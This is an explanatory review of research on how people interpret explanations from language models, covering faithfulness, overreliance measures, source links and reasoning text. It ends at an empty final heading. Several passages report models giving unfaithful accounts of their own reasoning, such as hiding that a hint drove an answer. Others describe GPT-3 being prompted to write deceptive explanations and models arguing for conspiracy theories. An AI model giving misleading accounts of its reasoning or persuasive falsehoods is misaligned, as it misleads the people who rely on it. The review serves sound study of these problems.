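# How people interpret explanations from language models, and whether shared code and diagrams help

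## What an explanation from a language model is, and how understanding of it is measured

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to what people type. When it answers a question, it usually adds an explanation, such as the working for a sum or the rule presented as the basis for a legal answer. People use these explanations to decide what to believe and do, but the explanations are just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

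Researchers want to know whether the supporting text helps readers catch a wrong answer, understand the material or learn something about the model itself. A reader can gain one of these without the others. Related work looks at shared artefacts, which are objects outside the conversation that the person and the model can both inspect, point to, change or run, such as a program, a test case, a graph or a proof that a computer can check.

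Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call the text supporting a model's answer an explanation, whether or not it describes how the model arrived at the answer. They suggest that models supply explanations unasked because people tend to prefer longer and more detailed replies, and developers tune models on people's preferences.

### Reasons for an answer, and accounts of the model

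Some explanations give reasons why an answer is correct. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model that gives 30 cm as the perimeter may explain that 25 + 144 = 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the sides sum to 30 cm. Anyone who knows the Pythagorean theorem can use these steps to check that the answer is correct, regardless of what happened inside the model.

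Other explanations are statements about the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. When someone asks Claude how it worked out that 36 + 59 = 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. The company's researchers traced the computation inside the model and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. Claude's explanation is a valid argument for 95 but a false account of how the model reached it.

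An explanation is faithful when it correctly describes what caused the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that readers cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will find the highlighted words more convincing and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the system relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose grading faithfulness by degree, because every explanation simplifies and would fail a strict test.

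Barez and colleagues break the idea into four conditions, which they call jointly necessary: changing the stated steps should change the answer, the answer should depend on those steps and not on something unmentioned, the text should omit nothing critical, and the reasoning should be sound. The last condition is hard to reconcile with the others, because Barez and colleagues also concede that a model can itself reason badly, and a faithful account of bad reasoning would have to be unsound.

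One common way to test for omissions is to put an answer in the prompt as a hint and check whether the model's reasoning text, the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, mentions using it. In results that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues pass on a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, every model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour, and for the best performers they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. So an explanation can leave out a cause and still carry information about what the model will do next. The predictors in that analysis were models, so it doesn't show whether people can extract that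 information.

### Trust, reliance and a hundred answers

Asking people how far they trust a system is one way to measure how they take its explanations, but their answers may not match how much they rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback on a deliberately unhelpful assistant. They rated its reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale, then followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, found a similar mismatch among students. One said of AI, "It's terrible at math", and the students relied on it anyway, in one case because nobody else was available at 2 AM.

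Ratings have some value, since in the experiments on bad advice they mostly tracked behaviour. But when the two differed, people's explicit judgements often reflected the advisor's quality even though their behaviour did not. Ratings are therefore a risky stand-in for reliance, because people can rate an advisor poorly and still follow its advice. A designer who saw only the 2.5 rating would wrongly conclude that the assistant could mislead hardly anyone.

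Experimenters mainly measure the share of the model's right answers that people accept and the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define overreliance as the second share. Reliance is appropriate to the extent that the first share is high and the second is low.

An invented example shows why both are necessary. A model answers 100 questions, 50 of them correctly. Readers judge each answer, first without an explanation and then with one.

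| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 30 of 50 (60%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 of 50 (30%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| All answers accepted | 45 | 55 |
| Correct judgements (right accepted, wrong rejected) | 65 | 65 |

The explanation made readers more likely to accept answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the gap between the two acceptance rates is 30 percentage points in both columns. An experimenter who reported only the first row would wrongly conclude that the explanation had helped.

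Overall accuracy can also mislead. At the acceptance rates in the table, if the model is right on 80 of the 100 questions, the explanation raises the number of correct judgements from 62 to 68. If the model is right on only 20, the explanation lowers it from 68 to 62. Readers are equally bad at telling right answers from wrong ones in all these cases. Accuracy changes only because the explanation makes them agree with the model more often, which helps when the model is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong.

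In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) call explanations with this effect "persuasive but not informative". They also report false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the table, false trust rises from 15 of 45 (33%) to 20 of 55 (36%). With 80 right answers and the same acceptance rates, it would rise from 11% to 12.5%, so false trust is hard to compare between studies whose models differ in accuracy.

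A fair objection to scoring reliance by whether the answer turned out right is that it can penalize sensible decisions. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the AI when it happens to be wrong, the scoring counts this as overreliance, even though deferring was sensible. They would rather ask whether the person deferred to whichever party could be expected to do better. The objection has less force when an experiment compares the same answers with and without explanations, because the experiment is measuring the change between conditions. Still, an overreliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model was right.

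A person can also reject an AI's wrong answer without finding the right one. Fok and Weld give the example of two people who can always tell when an AI is wrong. The AI is right 10% of the time. Working alone, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the AI, they are right 82% and 55% of the time, although their reliance scores are practically identical.

### The finding from before chatbots

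Much of this caution about measurement goes back to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Earlier experiments had reported that people decided better when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in those experiments the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together. In spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it will appear to help.

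So the researchers used an AI about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI scored 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. On the review tasks, workers earned a bonus only for accuracy above 90%, so they could not earn it by simply copying the AI. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and one or two written sentences for the logic questions.

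Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task compared with showing the AI's confidence score alone. On beer reviews, people who saw only the confidence score reached 89% accuracy, and those who also saw highlights supporting the AI's choice reached 88%. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's choice raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as in the invented table. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% over showing confidence when the AI was wrong. The researchers guess that most people could spot most of the AI's mistakes on that task themselves.

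The AI in these experiments was a small text classifier. A separate program estimated which words had influenced its output, and the explanations for the logic questions came from a preparation book and from one of the researchers. The experimental design is less dated than these systems, but the experiments did not test prose written by a current language model.

### When checking costs less than doing

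Vasconcelos and colleagues use effort to account for why a reasonable explanation can fail to help. People can put in effort, by doing the task themselves or checking what the AI offers, or they can simply go along with the AI. If checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, an explanation gives them no new reason to check. Reading an argument about a passage, for example, takes roughly as much thought as answering the question about the passage. An explanation should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and checking is easy.

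The researchers tested this with mazes in five experiments with a total of 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. For some participants, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the AI's choice. The path made no difference in small mazes (10 by 10), as the researchers had predicted, or in medium ones, which they had not predicted.

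In the second experiment, which is the most relevant to prose and diagrams, some participants got the same path in words beside the maze (left, left, up, right). The written path did no better than no explanation at any maze size. In a small exploratory follow-up with 15 people, the highlighting turned blue wherever the AI's path had crossed a wall, and acceptance of wrong exits fell to 0%. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze also reduced overreliance, which fits the idea that people weigh effort against reward.

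Whenever the simulated AI in the maze tasks was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who checked the path could see the error. An error in a language model's answer may not be visible in this way.

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations help people decide only as far as they let people verify the answer. Their main example is again a maze, where finding a route is slow but following a highlighted one is quick. Some problems in computer science likewise have solutions that are hard to find but easy to confirm. A sentence from a trusted source giving Ulm as Einstein's birthplace is enough to verify where he was born. Highlighted praise for the special effects is not enough to verify that a film review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Even in a maze, if the question is whether any route exists, a legal path proves that one does,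 but an illegal path does not rule one out.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three it also appeared without explanations. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, retrospectively, and some of their classifications seem debatable. For example, they count written rationales as verifiable for trivia questions but not for logic questions.

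Shared artefacts may also help because a person can run a program on a known input, or have a computer check a proof, with far less effort than it takes to produce the program or the proof. An artefact that takes as much work to inspect as the task takes to do should help no more than prose. The written path, for example, held the same information as the highlighted one but saved nobody any work.

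### Checking, understanding and predicting

Verifying a model's answer, comprehending it and predicting the model are different abilities. Suppose a model writes a short program that calculates the date of Easter. A person can compare its output with a printed list of dates and find an error in a minute. This is verification, a check of whether an answer or step is correct. Comprehension would mean being able to say what the lines do and why, or to adapt them to the Orthodox calendar without the model's help. Prediction would mean being able to say, for instance, whether the model would handle a similar request about Passover correctly. The printed list helps very little with comprehension or prediction.

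Faithfulness matters more in some cases than in others. Fok and Weld argue that for one isolated decision, it matters less than whether the reader can check the answer. People often reach a conclusion quickly and construct the justification afterwards, and others may still be able to check that justification. A list of all the weights in a large linear model, on the other hand, would be faithful but useless for checking the model's answer.

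Prediction is a more demanding test of understanding. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. A reader who believed the derivation showed how the model reached its answer would have no reason to expect a different hint to change that answer.

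### How two parties establish that they understand each other

Verification, comprehension and prediction can all be measured in a person reading alone. In conversation, people also need to know that the other person has understood them. The standard theory of how they do this comes from the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*. In one of their recorded exchanges, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and she answers no. In their account, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until he and Barbara had cleared this up.

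A contribution to a conversation thus has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, continued attention, or a next remark that fits. Barbara's query started a repair, which is the correction of a failure to hear or understand. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. It ends when both people believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, so the standard depends on the purpose. People generally need to repeat a telephone number word for word, but not gossip. What the two have established becomes part of their common ground, which is what both know and know they share.

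People also try to limit the effort they spend together on a conversation, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. A speaker may offer a rough description and let the listener fix it, because this takes the pair less effort than composing a perfect one. Pointing takes even less. One person, asked about the colour of "this flower" in a photograph, pointed to a flower and checked that it was the right one. People who are typing need a description, perhaps several, to make the same check. A diagram or program that both sides can see gives them something to point at again, and experiments with human pairs suggest that a shared view of the work removes the need for a good deal of the talk they use to confirm understanding.

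In this theory's terms, a long explanation from a language model is nearly all presentation. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, say that models harm grounding by, among other habits, giving overlong replies and leaving the person to do most of the work of alignment. They cite analyses showing that people and models differ in how often they seek clarification. They also doubt that the theory fully applies to conversations with models. A model can adopt a person's name for an object and keep using it without any shared plan or goal, whereas between two people such repetition would be decent evidence of understanding. They therefore test for common ground by whether a person and a model can coordinate their actions on a joint puzzle.

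## Question answering with and without explanations and sources

A chatbot's reply to a factual question usually contains an answer and supporting text, and sometimes links. Kim and colleagues studied how each part affects people's reliance on the reply. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person thought aloud while answering three questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. They could ask ChatGPT as much as they liked but could not search the web themselves.

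ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and in 9 of those 13 the person submitted the wrong answer. People were about as confident in these wrong answers (6.15 on a 7-point scale) as in the right answers they took from ChatGPT (5.97). They then retried the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

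Checking sources seemed to help more. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first, then opened the sources and found the mistake. Over both rounds, there were 11 cases where people reached the right answer although ChatGPT's was wrong, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

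Nine of the 16 also took ChatGPT's replies as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers, especially when the replies contained steps or citations. One said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". But a citation can support an answer without having helped produce it, and these readers had no way to tell whether it had.

### Eight kinds of reply

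The main experiment had 308 participants, all adults in the United States, and the researchers registered their design and analysis in advance. Each participant answered eight two-choice factual questions and saw one reply to each from a fictional model called Theta. The replies were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable links, and each participant saw all eight combinations once. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT and taken the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants didn't know that Theta was right half the time, and they got no feedback.

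| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' accuracy, all questions | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Confidence (1–7) when Theta was right | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence (1–7) when Theta was wrong | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
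| Opened a source when Theta was right | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Opened a source when Theta was wrong | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |

In the first column, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. They drew them from children's books of strange facts and kept the 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. The acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, and the differences between columns are more informative.

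Explanations raised participants' acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases, so this is not clear evidence that the explanations helped participants judge which answers to believe. When asked whether the reply justified its answer well, participants rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost the same, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7.

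Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. Without an explanation or sources, participants wrote a follow-up question for 71% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to 28%. People usually clear up misunderstandings in conversation by asking follow-up questions, so a satisfying explanation of a wrong answer may keep them from asking the question that would reveal the error. The experiment couldn't test this directly, because Theta never replied to the questions.

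Showing sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points, but it also raised acceptance of wrong ones by 8.7, undoing much of the 10-point drop.

At the rates in the table, showing sources with an explanation leads to more correct final answers than showing sources alone if the model is right more than about 57% of the time, and fewer if it is right less often. If the model is right 90% of the time, readers who see both would get 74% of answers correct, and readers who see only sources would get 69%. Readers who accepted every answer would get 90%, so on these questions people would reject many more right answers than wrong ones. They would presumably reject fewer right answers on questions where the right answer sounds less strange.

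### What the links did

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the gain may be because more careful readers were more likely to open the links.

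The 37% is also low. The links were real and relevant and usually led to accurate information, yet people who opened one still accepted the wrong answer in 63% of cases. Providing a link evidently doesn't ensure that the reader finds the relevant sentence in the source or believes that sentence over the model's answer.

Few people clicked the links, so *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, suggests the sources helped more through their credibility than through their contents. Credibility certainly played a part, since participants rated wrong answers with links but no explanation 3.90 out of 7 for justification, against 2.81 for wrong answers with neither. But credible-looking links should make every answer easier to believe, and acceptance of wrong answers fell. The contents must therefore have mattered to some people, and 45 participants wrote that they had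 overruled Theta when a source contradicted it.

The sources in this experiment were also better than many people encounter in practice. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) points to evidence that chatbots' citations can misrepresent a source or refer to one that doesn't exist. A fabricated link that nobody opens would make an answer seem more credible without supporting it.

### Contradictions

When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes. Its explanation gave Brazil's population as around 213 million and South America's as around 430 million. By those figures Brazil's share is about half, so a reader can see that the answer contradicts the explanation without any outside knowledge.

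People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on explanations and sources, because Kim and colleagues did not manipulate contradictions, and three of their 12 explanations of wrong answers happened to contain one. The comparison is therefore between three questions and nine others, which may have differed in how plausible the wrong answer was to begin with. A proper test would give everyone the same wrong answer, but give some people an explanation that contradicts itself and others one that doesn't.

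None of the explanations of right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment also can't show whether people would reject a right answer because its explanation did. Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, about seven in ten people still accepted a wrong answer whose own explanation refuted it.

### Length and falsehood

Longer explanations should help readers judge whether an answer is correct if readers assess the reasoning in them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Participants read a question and the model's reply, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

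The researchers measured how well readers' probability estimates separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, readers scored about 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored 75% to 78%. These probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

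In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the reply. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", in about nine words. Longer replies made readers more confident but did not improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word replies. Both figures are probably lower than in normal use, because the researchers assigned the phrases "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" regardless of how likely the answer was to be right.

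Those phrases had a large effect on confidence, which suggests choosing phrases that match the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their data using only the ratings where the phrase happened to match. People were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones than they had been with ordinary explanations. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they could tell when to doubt the model but still didn't know the right answer. This problem could not appear in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where each question had only two possible answers and anyone who rejected the wrong one had found the right one.

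People face a harder test when an explanation is written to support a falsehood. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3 write an honest and a deceptive explanation for each of 28 news headlines. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". In its deceptive explanation, GPT-3 called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour. The 589 participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation.

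A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less susceptible, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

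Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison was not part of their registered plan. Some of the difference could be because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move their ratings when the AI agrees with them than when it disagrees.

Later work with newer models supports a more modest conclusion, that there is little reason to expect better models to make false arguments easier to resist. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could shift belief substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. However, large changes of mind were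 more common when the model argued against the conspiracy, and a later correction could reverse the effect of arguing for it. The study tested whole conversations rather than explanations attached to an answer.

Readers in the headline experiment noticed one kind of flaw. Some deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if every statement in them were true. For false headlines, belief ratings were 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones, which roughly cancelled the average increase from an explanation. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. Readers can spot this flaw from the text alone, like the contradiction about Brazil, but to spot a false premise that fits the verdict, they must already know it is false or look it up.

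### Passages on the page

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with source material about a year before the experiment on Theta. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Eighty crowd workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that other crowd workers had written to fool readers. One group saw only the claim. The second also saw ChatGPT's explanation, the third saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the fourth saw both. The fifth saw arguments for and against each claim, which reduced overreliance but lowered accuracy when the single explanation was right.

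| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall accuracy was nearly the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and people took less than half as long with explanations. But on claims where ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than people who had nothing to read.

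The group that saw only passages had another advantage, though. They never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so they could not simply agree with it. It is fairer to compare people who saw an explanation alone with people who saw an explanation and passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, accuracy was 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. With 16 people per group that difference was not significant, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real benefit. Even people who had the passages and took almost three minutes on a claim followed a wrong explanation more often than not.

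When people who saw only the explanation recognized that it was wrong, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx, New York. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer chances to catch errors this way.

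### Linking each claim to its evidence

A list of sources is one of the simplest shared artefacts. Readers can open the sources and compare them with the answer, but they have to find the relevant passages themselves. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that people using commercial chatbots hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform it tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still mostly high, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

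If the problem is that checking takes too much effort, as the maze experiments suggested, more precise links between answers and sources should help. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that splits a model's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in a set of scientific papers. It flags evidence in the answer that the papers may not support, and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. In the comparison system, which was more like existing products, clicking on a highlighted sentence brought up the source text.

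Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA tried both systems. They had four papers on Mars exploration, and in each task they had about 20 minutes to improve a draft of roughly 300 words written by a model. One draft compared the four papers, and the other defended one of them against critics. Participants could ask a chatbot questions about the papers as they worked.

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than without it (4.22). Their reliance on the model was nearly the same, at 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without, measured by how much of the draft survived editing, where 1 means that nothing changed. Participants clicked on the evidence more often with PaperTrail, 12.5 times on average compared with 8.3, but the number of clicks varied so much from person to person that the difference was not significant. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

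Participants gave some reasons in their comments. Over half mentioned the lack of time, and new questions took around 90 seconds to process. One person wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others complained that the screen was cluttered and that they could read only a line or two at a time. The system made the evidence easier to find, but using it took extra work.

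The measure of reliance is also flawed because it counts changed words, whether or not the changes fixed anything. A researcher who carefully checked a sentence and found it correct would score the same as one who never read it. The links were also attached to the chatbot's answers, not to the draft that people were editing. To act on a warning, a participant had to notice a weak claim in an answer and then work out whether the draft had the same weakness. The result shows that people can become more sceptical without editing more, but not whether claim-level links help them find errors, because nobody counted the errors.

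A different use of links gave a more encouraging result in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), which tested citations that connect a chatbot's statement about a dataset to the analysis behind it, with the steps and results in a floating window. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct statements as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, people rated incorrect statements as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the analysis code. Both differences were in the right direction, though they were in ratings of accuracy rather than decisions. The researchers suspect that citations worked better than code for incorrect statements because people found the steps and results easier to follow.

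## Judging exam answers that the reader cannot check

The scientists who used PaperTrail could go back to the papers, but someone reading a model's answer to a hard physics problem may have nothing else to go on. To create this situation, Palod and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology.

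The readers were high-school graduates, who should be able to follow the steps of an explanation without being able to produce them. Readers who could solve the problems themselves wouldn't need the explanations and might ignore them, so the experiment would end up measuring their knowledge of physics. Every kind of explanation would look equally useless if the readers had never seen an integral, because they couldn't make sense of any of them.

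Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers wanted a model this unreliable because people who accept every answer from a nearly perfect model are nearly always right, whatever explanation they see.

The study had five groups of about 25 people. The first saw only the question and the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning text, and the third saw a summary of it instead, which is closer to what commercial chatbots display. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote these arguments from the question and the answer alone.

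One question asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and R1 correctly gave π²/4 − 2. In the reasoning text, R1 applies a symmetry rule, checks whether the rule is always valid by deriving it again, and then integrates by parts twice. The summary keeps the symmetry rule but replaces the integration with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find", which removes the part where a slip would be easiest to spot. The argument against the answer includes warnings that someone might mistake the function for an odd one or get a sign wrong, but it doesn't point to an actual mistake, since there isn't one. A careful reader could take that as a good sign, but the same warnings would fit almost any integral.

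### What each group accepted

The main measure is false trust:

False trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% | 41.9% |
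| Summary of reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, correct or not, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their figures only weakly support this.

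They write that reasoning text and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation, but false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. In a footnote, they attribute this to readers being unable to tell whether an answer is right when they see only the answer. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations gave readers some useful information.

The results for the reasoning text are the clearest problem for Palod and colleagues' conclusion. People who saw it accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, and accepted right answers nearly 15 percentage points more often. Their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers were as far apart as those of people who saw two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues also say that only the two-sided group did better than the answer-only group on both right and wrong answers,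 but the summary group did too.

Unlike reasoning text, two-sided arguments did not increase the share of answers people accepted. The two-sided group accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same as the answer-only group, but more of the answers it accepted were right. The reasoning-text group accepted 64.5%. Two-sided arguments are preferable if the main concern is people accepting wrong answers, although people who read them still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

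### What 25 people per group can show

Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Half of these were about the same two answers, because four of the eight questions were the same for everyone. The two-sided group's rate of 46.9% has a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 57%, which includes the rate of every other group except the one that saw only an argument for the answer.

Two results about judgement were significant in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between questions. People given two-sided arguments judged more answers correctly than people given only the answer (p = 0.032), and they were less likely to accept wrong answers than people given one-sided arguments (p = 0.017). But these were two of 12 comparisons, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for that number.

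In a simpler comparison of percentages, the two-sided group judged correctly 7.3 percentage points more often than the answer-only group, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. This method treats each person's eight judgements as independent, which would normally make the interval too narrow. It is odd that it still gave the more cautious result, and this is a reason not to rely heavily on the p-values.

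People shown reasoning text accepted 14.6 points more of the right answers than people shown only the answer, the largest difference in the table. Palod and colleagues don't report a test of this difference because they compared every group with the two-sided group. The answer-only group accepted 54.2% of wrong answers, and the two-sided group accepted 46.9%. An experiment of this kind would need over 180 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. With 25 per group, it is reasonable to think that some explanation may be better than none, but not to rank the four kinds.

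### Readers who thought they knew the answer

Before seeing R1's answer, people said whether they knew the solution immediately, might work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. In the answer-only group, people judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they said they knew the solution, 47.4% when they thought they might work it out, and 46.7% when they said they could not solve it. The design therefore largely worked, because people who couldn't solve a problem were guessing when they had no explanation.

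Palod and colleagues say that two-sided arguments help most when people are not confident that they can solve the problem. Results in the middle category fit this claim. People there judged 64.0% of answers correctly with two-sided arguments, compared with 61.7% with reasoning text and 51.8% with summaries. But among people who said they could not solve the problem at all, those with reasoning text did slightly better than those with two-sided arguments (58.9% against 56.7%) and had lower false trust.

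When people said they knew the solution, the two-sided group did worst, at 61.5%. Perhaps some of them abandoned a correct judgement after reading the arguments against the answer. But 61.5% could be 8 correct judgements out of 13, or 16 out of 26, so the result may depend on only a few judgements.

### Which explanations people found helpful

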